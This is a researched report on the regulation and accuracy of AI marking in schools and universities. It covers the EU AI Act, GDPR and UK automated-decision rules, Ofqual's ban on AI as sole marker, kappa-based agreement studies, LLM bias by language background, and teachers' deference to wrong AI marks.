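Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An obvious example is a camera system that tells a teacher which pupils look bored. Human oversight does not make such a system legal, because the ban applies even if the teacher ignores everything it reports. In separate guidelines in 2025, the Commission interpreted the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. On that reading, an AI tutor is still allowed to infer from a pupil's typed messages that she is frustrated.

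The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027 for all Annex III uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the postponed areas.

Some tools may have longer to comply. The Act generally covers systems already on the market before its rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, presumably including tools made for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An LLM-based tool may change a good deal before then, but the draft guidelines do not specify whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant design change. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about the amendment, several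 member states had not yet appointed national authorities to supervise some AI systems.

### Marks that count and marks that do not

Under the Commission's narrow reading of entry (b), an AI system evaluates learning outcomes only if the evaluation contributes to a summative result, such as a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts towards one. This excludes AI tutors, adaptive practice and dashboards that show teachers how pupils are progressing, because they support learning continuously and generally do not make final decisions. It also excludes apps that pupils choose to use, unless they lead to a recognised certificate.

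This line is defensible. A wrong mark in a final grade can affect a pupil for years, whereas she can often put right a wrong comment on practice work, and a small company that makes a pronunciation app would struggle with the paperwork for a high-risk system. But the line can separate tools used on the same piece of schoolwork. The tool that proposes 13 out of 20 for Ruth's history essay on Wednesday is high-risk because the mark counts towards her term grade. The tool that commented on Tuesday's draft is not high-risk if its provider sells it only for feedback, even though its bad advice may have lowered her mark.

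The Commission's example of a learning assistant shows that a tool can support formative assessment and still be high-risk. The assistant gives students feedback as they work, and at the end of each unit it generates a report with grades, strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. The Commission classes it as high-risk because teachers also use the reports to inform the grades they award at the end of the academic period.

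Suppose two schools buy the same software. In one, only the pupils read its reports. In the other, a teacher who cannot decide between two grades in June opens the year's reports and follows them. The software and its errors are the same, but only the second school has let it influence a grade, perhaps nine months after the first report. A teacher who reads the reports all year but grades without opening them falls in between, because she is unlikely to forget what she read.

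A provider has to classify its product before selling it, and so before teachers have used it. Under the Commission's draft, classification generally depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that promotes its unit reports as a help with grading therefore sells a high-risk system, while one that consistently tells schools to keep the reports out of grading probably does not. This makes the rule workable, but the Commission's explanation of the learning assistant refers to what teachers do with the output. The draft does not explain how a provider should treat a use that it advises against but everybody expects.

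Entry (c) has a similar problem. An adaptive system that adjusts the difficulty of materials is not high-risk, but one that determines the most suitable course or training module for a student to take next is. In software that serves one exercise after another, a harder exercise and a new module may be much the same. The tutor's summary that led Ruth's teacher to move her to a slower group is also hard to classify. If the provider offers the summary as general information, the tutor looks like an ordinary dashboard, but if the summary also recommends a group, the tutor starts to resemble the placement tools that the Commission counts as high-risk.

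The line is least convincing for cheating. Entry (d) covers tests, which the Commission takes to mean controlled situations such as written or oral exams. Checking homework, essays or other assignments for plagiarism falls outside the entry because the pupil wrote them unsupervised and the check involves no live monitoring. The draft's example is software that compares work with a database of existing content. It does not mention AI detectors, but the same reasoning would exclude them. Yet a teacher can check a plagiarism match by reading the two passages side by side. If a detector rates Ruth's coursework 80% likely to be AI-written, her teacher has no source to compare it with. If the coursework counts towards her grade, an accusation of cheating could harm her as much as one made in an exam hall, where the Act would require a trained overseer with the authority to override the software.

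### Marking with a general-purpose chatbot

A teacher can mark essays without a specialist tool by pasting them into ChatGPT. The European Commission's draft guidelines could apply very broadly to such general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as suitable for all sorts of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable, as marking essays clearly is. A line in the terms of service does not exclude marking if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

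Suppose instead that the provider clearly rules out grading in all its materials, but a school uses the chatbot for end-of-year marks anyway. The school has then changed the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and under Article 25 it may take on the duties of a provider. The same can happen to a group of schools that puts its own name on a high-risk marking tool. A provider has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it for oversight, and hardly any school could do this for someone else's model. The rule gives schools a strong reason to buy a tool designed for marking, but it also gives teachers who use a chatbot a reason not to tell anyone.

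### Automated decisions under data protection law

Data protection law has applied to schools' software for years, whether or not it contains AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for explicit consent, certain contracts and decisions that other laws authorise with safeguards. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, adds that such decisions should not concern a child. A mark on a practice quiz is almost certainly too minor for Article 22. Refusing a pupil a school place is significant enough, and so in all likelihood is a grade that determines whether a pupil gets a place. It is less clear whether placing a pupil in a lower set for a term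 is significant enough.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would protect hardly anybody if a school could avoid it by having a teacher click "approve". In December 2023 the Court of Justice made this kind of evasion harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, an AI mark that teachers nearly always accept might be the decision, even if a teacher signs the report card. That reading would fit the idea of nominal oversight, but the case concerned credit, and a court could see a teacher's role differently.

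The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to data protection took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The law does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or do not count. The ICO has long advised that a token check by someone without the authority or competence to change the result is not enough.

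The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement used to be unlawful in the UK unless an exception applied. Most are now lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. For a school, the test therefore mostly determines whether a pupil has these rights. A school that wrongly believes its teachers are meaningfully involved will not offer these safeguards. The ICO found that employers had made this mistake about recruitment software.

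The teacher who approves 160 essay marks in 40 minutes would probably fail the UK test, even though she has the authority to change them. Reading ten of the essays closely might not be enough for the other 150 pupils, because the wording refers to involvement in "the decision", which suggests that she must be involved in deciding each pupil's mark. The UK test comes closer than the AI Act to assessing what the overseer actually did, but neither specifies how long she should take.

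### England's rule against AI as sole marker

A stricter rule applies to public exams in England. In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that award qualifications) that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations (Ofqual, 2024). This is partly because an assessor must be a person, which rules out software. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

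Ofqual's other reason is precaution. It worries that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how AI awards marks could make results unfair. More accurate AI would weaken this reason, but the definition would still apply unless Ofqual rewrote it. Ofqual has left that possibility open by saying that it would need more evidence before accepting AI as a sole marker in such a high-stakes process.

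The rule bars one arrangement but doesn't describe a good one. The definition includes a person who reviews marking, so it could perhaps cover an examiner who only looks over AI marks, and it doesn't state how closely she must look. Ofqual sees a role for AI in complementing and checking human marking. If the examiner marks first and the AI then flags possible mistakes, she at least forms her own view before seeing the AI's output.

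An exam board in England could not use AI as the sole marker of some answers, even if people marked the rest. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, the professional body for digital assessment, favourably describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses. The system automatically referred low-confidence answers to a human. The association argues that human markers also get tired and become less consistent, so a good system should use their expertise where it helps most. This is a fair point about the marking as a whole, but if nobody checked the high-confidence answers, AI would be their sole marker.

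Ofqual published a new version of its AI policy on 16 July 2026. The summary is warmer in tone and refers to efficiency, productivity and growth, which the 2024 summary did not. However, Ofqual states in its notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that the regulatory approach "remains the same". In a January working paper, Ofqual (2026) had already repeated that AI cannot be the only means of determining a student's mark. In 2023 Ofqual also told awarding organisations that using AI as the only invigilator of a remote exam was unlikely to comply with its requirements. In *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, the exam software company RM still considers AI-only invigilation incompatible with those requirements. RM, which is adding AI marking to its platform, notes that some other countries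 want to move faster than Ofqual seems to allow.

Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, was blunter in a speech two weeks before the update. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that he accepted AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, but called it "not actually as good as you might think" at marking. He argued that people "must remain in charge" and wanted legislation to make clear what AI may and may not do.

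The sole-marker rule covers only regulated qualifications. Gateway, which awards vocational qualifications, applies it both to its own marking and to work that its centres mark. The rule does not cover mock exams or ordinary term grades, so an English school could let AI alone mark Ruth's history essay if the essay did not count towards a qualification. Ofqual classes marking software that follows a grid set by human experts, and cannot adapt beyond it, as a "non-AI technical system".

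Ofqual leaves more to judgement on suspected cheating. In April 2026 it published *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment*, its advice for awarding organisations. According to Digital Watch's summary, *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, detection software should supply evidence but not settle a case by itself, because it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

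### Standards for classroom tools and non-binding advice

The Department for Education, which oversees classroom tools in England, published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and turned them into product safety standards a year later. The standards are mainly for developers and for schools choosing products. Products should filter harmful content, record pupils' use, and alert a member of staff when a pupil looks for something harmful or discloses that she may be in danger. The department wants reports that non-expert staff can understand and that do not add too much to their workload. The overseer's time gets more attention here than in most official texts. The 2026 version also covers pupils' thinking and emotional development. For example, it discourages tools that give complete answers straight away.

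The alerts are about safeguarding, however, so a tutor could meet this part of the standards and still teach Ruth a wrong step in algebra without anyone finding out. The department relies on professional responsibility for the accuracy of what staff produce with AI. Whoever produces a document is responsible for its quality, together with their school, whatever tool they used. This makes clear who is to blame for errors but does not guarantee teachers time to check for them.

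International guidance tends to cover training better than the authority and time teachers need to oversee AI. In its 2023 guidance, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, proposed a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with generative AI and asked governments to regulate the tools and prepare teachers. In 2024 it published a competency framework for teachers. The framework begins with human agency and accountability and has three levels, from basic understanding to creating new uses of AI. A ministry could base a decent training course on it, but teachers would still have to ask their school whether they may overrule its software.

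The European Commission's guidelines for educators, first published in 2022 and updated in 2026, apply whether or not a tool is high-risk. The 2022 edition listed questions for schools to ask themselves. Some were good tests of oversight, such as whether teachers can notice anomalies or possible discrimination in decisions that affect students, whether they can intervene, and whether there are safeguards against relying too much on the system. But a school could answer "no" to all of them and keep using the system without breaking any rule.

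The US Department of Education has supported human oversight under two administrations but required little of it. Its 2023 report on AI in teaching recommended keeping "humans in the loop" and rejected the idea that AI could replace teachers. In July 2025, the department told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI, and it set out principles that included leadership by educators. Neither document specifies who should review which output, or for how long.

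State and district rules are more detailed and vary widely. Washington State's education office has recommended since 2024 that every use of AI start with a human question and end with a human reviewing the result. This applies to both teachers and pupils, and equally to making a poster and assigning a final grade. Ohio required its public school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but the legislature let them decide much of what oversight should involve. New York City bans AI grading, which is stricter than either state's approach.

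## How closely AI marks match human judgement

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should understand what a system can and cannot do. A supplier's claim of "90% accuracy" for a marking tool adds little to that understanding. Ruth's history teacher needs to know how often the tool's marks differ from those of good human markers on essays like Ruth's, by how much and in which direction. She also needs to know whether the errors fall mainly on certain pupils or at one end of the scale, so that she can check those marks first. And she needs some idea of how often two good human markers disagree about the same essay, because no tool can agree with both when they do.

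### Reliability and validity

A marking tool is reliable if it gives the same work the same mark every time. Its marks are valid if they measure what they should, such as the quality of a historical argument. A tool that gave one mark for every fifty words would be perfectly reliable, but a history teacher would learn very little from its marks. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) point out that validity can get worse over time. If a tool rewards long-winded essays, teachers will eventually teach pupils to write them.

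LLMs mark more consistently than the randomness in their text generation might suggest. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, three LLMs re-marked 100 undergraduate essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The researchers set the randomness to its minimum, which teachers usually can't do in ordinary chatbots. Because the models repeated their marks so often, a teacher who gets the same mark twice learns almost nothing about whether it is right.

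Validity is harder to test because there is no independent record of the mark each essay deserves, so most studies compare the AI's marks with human ones. Close agreement is some evidence of validity, but a tool that only rewards length can also agree with human markers on most essays.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of scripts to which the human and the AI give the same mark. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if most scripts get a middling mark, and the measure treats a miss of one mark like a miss of five. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in research on automated marking, deals with both problems:

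κ = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ ]

Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts that got mark i from the human and mark j from the AI. Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if the two sets of marks were unrelated. It equals the number of scripts the human gave mark i, times the number the AI gave mark j, divided by the total number of scripts. The formula squares the gap between the marks, so a two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

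Suppose that a teacher and an AI each mark 100 scripts out of 2:

| | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Teacher gives 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They agree exactly on 20 + 40 + 20 = 80 scripts. The other 20 are each one mark apart, so the top of the fraction is 20 × 1² = 20. By chance alone, each of the four cells that are one mark apart would hold 25 × 50 / 100 = 12.5 scripts, and each of the two corner cells that are two marks apart would hold 25 × 25 / 100 = 6.25. The bottom of the fraction is therefore:

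(4 × 12.5 × 1²) + (2 × 6.25 × 2²) = 50 + 50 = 100

This gives κ = 1 − 20/100 = 0.8, which is higher than in most of the essay studies below.

The AI marked ten of these scripts too low. Suppose that twenty of the hundred pupils are writing in their second language, and that all ten under-marked scripts are theirs. Half of that group has lost a mark, and nobody outside it has. The numbers in the table stay the same, so kappa is still 0.8. To find the problem, somebody has to separate the scripts by group and look at the direction of the errors, which kappa doesn't show because it squares each error.

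### Maths answers, school writing and short answers

Agreement varies a lot with the task, and can be very close in mathematics with a detailed mark scheme. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering degrees. For each question, the LLM received an image of the answer and a list of criteria, such as applying the right formula, and decided only whether the answer met each one. Ordinary software added up the points. The correlation with the human marks was between 0.92 and 0.97 in the four papers, and the average gap was between 4.7% and 7.1% of the full mark range. These correlations are not directly comparable with kappa, because an AI that gave every student five marks fewer than the human marker would still have a perfect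 correlation. The method also makes the AI's marking easier to oversee. If the AI withholds a point because the student forgot a negative square root, a teacher can check that in seconds, whereas a comment that an essay lacks depth takes longer to check.

Writing is harder to mark, but some school systems already use software for it. In 2025, New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, used a commercial system for live marking of its national literacy writing assessment, and people marked the responses near the pass boundary. NZQA was also developing its own model by then and used it to help check the marking. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared that model with human markers on about 37,000 responses. On a four-point scale, the two gave the same mark 80% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.717. The review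 puts typical agreement between two human markers at about 0.6, but that figure comes from other essays, and the review's comparison covers mainly pupils near the pass boundary. The model also gave fewer top marks, apparently because it often gave a 3 where a person had given a 4, though this may not matter much in an assessment that pupils either pass or fail.

The British company No More Marking, where Christodoulou and Wheadon work, first asked LLMs to mark each piece of writing separately, but the LLMs made "baffling errors". The company now uses comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces and picks the better one, and software combines thousands of these choices into a scale. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (aged 11 to 14) at 177 UK secondary schools. The AI, an LLM that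 the company does not name, agreed with 83% of teachers' 133,983 decisions. Christodoulou and Wheadon say two teachers typically agree about 85% of the time. Guessing would match half the decisions, so 83% is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Schools Week reported that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions in an earlier trial, compared with 87% agreement between teachers in a previous assessment.

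The company produced these figures about its own product. It also examined the largest disagreements and blames them on people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. This explanation is plausible, and in the company's main example the AI had correctly transcribed a good piece of writing that was hard to read. It would be more convincing if outside markers had reviewed the disagreements without knowing which decision was the AI's.

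*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers to the same ten questions. Even the best models fell short of the agreement between human markers, and they did worse on reading questions than on science. How well people agreed with each other about a question did not predict how well the AI would mark it, and some of the questions people found easiest to mark were among the hardest for the AI. Teachers therefore can't rely on their own sense of which answers are tricky when deciding which of the AI's marks to check.

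Most of these results come from models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so they are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Published results may also make AI marking look better than it is. Hardy notes that nearly all other papers using the same answers leave out either kappa or some of the ten questions, and suspects that researchers are hiding bad results.

Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025), in *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, tested AI marking on short biology answers from 2,861 undergraduates, on which human experts had agreed 80% of the time. Even with a model answer to work from, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse than smaller models trained on marked answers to similar questions. An exam board has such answers from past years, but a class teacher may have none.

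### Essays at three universities

The most detailed recent test of AI marking on long essays comes from universities, and its results may not carry over to schools. In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments by students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University, and reported the results in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026). The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026, and the OpRaise report are earlier accounts of the same study, so they do not count as separate evidence.

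The best kappa for agreement between AI and human marks was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. When the researchers combined the three models' marks, the result fell in the same degree class as the human mark 63%, 53% and 35% of the time, respectively. Each essay had only one official mark, so the researchers took their human benchmark from older studies of psychology marking, in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Agreement between AI and human marks was within this range at Cambridge, but near the bottom of it or below it at the other two universities.

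Cambridge's announcement suggested that the AI did worse at Manchester Metropolitan because students' grades there were more spread out. The later paper tested this and found that the mix of grades explained only about 12% of the gap in average error between the two universities. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing, local marking habits, or less consistent human marks, which would not be a fault in the AI. Whatever the cause, a supplier's results from other institutions are weak evidence about how a tool will perform in a new one. Corsi and colleagues recommend testing the tool locally, and again whenever the underlying model changes.

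All three models bunched their marks around 60 out of 100. Where human markers put two essays ten marks apart, the AI put them only about three marks apart on average. Essays that human markers gave a first-class mark (70 or more) got about 12 marks less from the AI, and those they marked below 50 got about 12 more. Part of this would happen with any second marker, because extreme marks are often partly due to luck. But the AI marks were also less spread out overall, with a standard deviation between 46% and 83% of the human one.

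Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) describes the same bunching in the marks that two versions of ChatGPT gave 50 bioscience essays. The largest gap on a single essay was 40 marks. ChatGPT's average mark was usually higher than the human average, whereas the models in the three-university study all marked more harshly than people. A teacher therefore cannot assume that AI marks are generally too high or too low.

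Bunching also makes errors harder to spot. A teacher short of time might sensibly check only the AI's highest and lowest marks. But if an outstanding essay that deserves 75 gets 63, it will be in the middle with dozens of ordinary ones, and she will not check it.

The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model. No model improved when explicitly told not to bunch its marks or when given the university's full rubric, and the rubric made Gemini noticeably worse. Stretching the marks out afterwards raised Claude's kappa from 0.39 to 0.49, but it also increased the average error from 7.4 marks to 7.6. A supplier could therefore advertise a much better kappa even though its marks were, on average, slightly further from the human ones.

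A second AI was also not a good check on the first. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with human markers. The models also rated their confidence in each mark, but these ratings were uninformative. A system that refers only low-confidence answers to a human, like the one the e-Assessment Association praised, needs a better measure of confidence than the LLM's own ratings.

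The AI marks also depended more on style than the human marks did. Measurable features of the writing, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, together with the student's university, explained 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in human marks. Longer essays got higher marks from both. Essays with more complex sentences got higher marks from the AI, but sentence complexity had no detectable link to human marks. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to worry that AI may undermark pupils who have good ideas but write in plain or unusual English.

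### Differences between groups of pupils

The most detailed recent measurements concern language background. For *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3, an LLM that anyone can download, on 480 marked essays and tested it on 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for people with other first languages. Human markers had put each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the same band 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Overall agreement was respectable, but there were large differences between language groups, much as in the example of the 100 scripts. Of the essays that human markers had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Within each band, writers with European first languages scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a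 five-point scale than those with East Asian first languages.

Uneven training data does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the training essays, yet the model marked one group harshly and the other generously. Gayed offers two other explanations. The bands are wide, so German speakers in the high band may write better than Japanese speakers in the same band. Or the model may penalise habits of organisation or phrasing that come from a writer's first language and should not affect the mark.

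The study's figures fit both explanations. The model marked German and Hindi speakers generously and Japanese and Arabic speakers harshly. Human markers had placed the first two groups in the high band most often and the other two least often. The model's marks could therefore reflect real differences in ability, since a stronger group would naturally have more writers in the upper part of each band. But a model that had learned to treat signs of a Japanese first language as signs of weak English would produce the same pattern, and would be unfair to a Japanese speaker who writes very well. The exact human scores might show which explanation is right, but only the bands are public.

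The evidence on ethnicity is older and more limited. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of LLMs in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 marked identical writing attributed to imaginary 8th-grade pupils. The scores changed with the pupil's race, social background and type of school. Hardy gives a similar example, in which ChatGPT gave a child's story 1 out of 2 when the prompt called the pupil "White" and 0 when it said "Black". A single pair of outputs does not show how often this happens. A school can keep race out of the prompt, but *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models pick up clues to a writer's background from style alone. On dialect, Hardy cites research showing that LLMs in general respond differently to African American English, but that research does not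 measure the effect on marks.

In its comment on the review by Dong and colleagues, NZQA says its model performs comparably across gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic groups, in line with human marking. However, comparing the model with human markers cannot rule out a bias that both share.

Human markers have biases. Schaus and Ronval cite studies in which an average script got a higher mark straight after weak ones, untidy handwriting lowered marks for content, and markers' severity drifted over long sessions. In *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025) also list racial and gender bias, and the halo effect, in which a teacher's earlier experience of a pupil affects later marks.

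An LLM does not get tired, and if it marks each script in a separate run, earlier scripts cannot influence the mark. But in Warr's experiment, ChatGPT 3.5's scores also depended on what had come earlier in the conversation, so a teacher who pastes thirty essays into one chat may bring back the order effect she hoped to avoid.

### Ofqual's comparison of marking systems

Ofqual has examined what evidence would justify AI marking in high-stakes exams. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, its January 2026 working paper, compares four types of system. The main differences are these:

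| | Older engine using chosen features | Neural network trained on marked answers | LLM trained further on marked answers | LLM that only gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can experts fully trace how it reached a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it reward the right things? | Designers control this | Needs investigation | Needs investigation | Needs investigation |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
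| Can it learn bias from human marks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it learn bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four types is best in every respect. An LLM given only a prompt cannot copy the habits of a particular exam board's markers, but it may have learned other habits from training data that the board can't inspect. Only testing can show how reliable each type's marks are.

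Ofqual's paper argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, partly because developers may have different aims for an AI. Agreement is a natural test if they want it to reproduce human marking, flaws included. But an AI meant to improve on human marking must sometimes disagree with people, and developers need other evidence that it is right in those cases. They also need to know what influences the marks, and methods for explaining AI are of limited use because they can mislead. The paper adds that an AI that marks alone, which Ofqual's rules already forbid, would need stronger evidence than one that only checks human marking.

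Williamson adds that, in the longer term, exam boards may lose the expertise they need to judge the AI if people mark less, and pupils may learn to write for the software. Christodoulou has tried to think of a way to trick No More Marking's AI judges into giving undeserved top marks, and so far has not found one. Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. An exam board would need evidence for the particular qualification, candidates and types of question. This matches the results at the three universities, where the same models with the same prompts did much better at one than at another.

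### Inconsistent human markers

A supporter of AI marking could reply that human markers would fail some of these tests too. They disagree with each other, and nobody can fully trace how they reach a mark. Schaus and Ronval cite research suggesting that markers often form an overall impression first and then choose rubric levels to match it. A teacher's written reasons may therefore be no more reliable than an LLM's as an account of how the mark was reached.

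Human inconsistency also makes AI look worse than it is in these studies. If each human mark equals the essay's true quality plus a random error, and two human markers correlate at 0.6, a tool that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either marker at only √0.6, or about 0.77. An AI could therefore be more accurate than both markers and still disagree with each quite often. This may explain how New Zealand's model can agree with a human marker more closely than two human markers typically agree with each other. But a model that had learned prejudices common to most markers could also show this level of agreement, so the comparison does not show that the model marks better than they do.

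Systematic marking errors distort a pupil's average more than random errors of the same size, because they don't cancel out. Suppose a pupil writes ten essays in a year for different markers, and each mark is typically four too high or too low, at random. Her average will typically be out by 4/√10, or about 1.3 marks. If an AI instead takes four marks off every essay because of how she writes, her average will be four marks too low. A teacher who dislikes her style could also mark her down consistently, but this would affect only that teacher's classes, whereas a popular AI tool could affect similar pupils in hundreds of schools.

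Inconsistency among human markers is arguably a better reason to add AI as a second marker than to replace the human one. The University of Cambridge suggests using large gaps between human and AI marks to pick out essays for another person to review. This would catch some mistakes by tired markers, but it would not save marking time.

People can measure a consistent bias and sometimes correct it. Corsi and colleagues reduced Claude's average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7 by adding 3.9 marks to every essay. But adding the same amount to every essay still leaves a pupil at a disadvantage if the tool undervalues their writing more than other pupils'.

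## Whether teachers catch errors when they review AI marks

If a marking tool gives Ruth's history essay 13 out of 20 when it deserves 16, she comes to no harm as long as her teacher notices and corrects the mark. Most official guidance relies on teachers to do this, but very few experiments have tested whether they do. In the largest experiment, teachers left much of the error uncorrected even though the right mark was easy to work out. Evidence from universities and medicine is more mixed.

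### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias could lead Ruth's teacher to accept the AI's mark of 13 without really checking it, and anchoring could lower her own mark to 14 even if she reads the essay carefully. More time would help with automation bias but might not help with anchoring, since she has already seen the AI's mark.

A common way to measure the pull of advice is to ask people for a judgement before and after they see it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe this formula, put here in terms of marks:

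weight of advice = (final mark − first mark) / (AI mark − first mark)

If Ruth's teacher first gives the essay 16, then sees the AI's 13 and settles on 14.5, the weight is (14.5 − 16) / (13 − 16) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and 1 would mean she adopted its mark.

It can be reasonable for a teacher to give the AI's mark some weight. The average of two independent judgements is usually more accurate than either alone, so a teacher who moves halfway towards a good tool's mark will probably mark better. But it is a problem if she moves just as far when the tool's mark is bad.

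### The experiment with Greek teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece a deliberately wrong mark to review online. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in their own subject, a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others saw an answer with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

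The table shows how far these marks were from the correct mark, on average. If a teacher left the 5 unchanged, the mark would be 3 points from the correct one.

| | Teachers told that a colleague gave the 5 | Teachers told that an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 (the 5 was harsh) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Work deserved 2 (the 5 was generous) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark of 5 was harsh, the AI label made teachers' marks less accurate. The difference was 0.3 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, and 0.2 points, or about 14%, before adjustment. When the 5 was generous, the label made no detectable difference.

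The 22% is the study's main result, but the size of all four gaps seems at least as worrying. Teachers' marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points even though they had a list of correct parts that made the right mark almost obvious, which they would not have for real essays. However, every teacher in the experiment saw a proposed mark, so nobody knows how accurate they would have been without one. Some may simply have felt that 2 out of 10 was too low for a pupil who had tried. The experiment shows that an AI label can make harsh errors harder to correct, but it does not measure the overall effect of anchoring.

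Teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a human colleague, yet they deferred to it more when it was harsh. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A school that picks its keenest technology user to oversee AI marking may not be choosing the most sceptical reviewer.

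Goulas and colleagues think that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent and so left its mark alone. This is plausible, but the teachers rated the AI's competence only after marking, and may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

The same researchers have registered a follow-up study, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), that would fill the main gap. They planned to show about 1,500 teachers either no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation, and to make some of the AI marks wrong. The registry entry lists no results.

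### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

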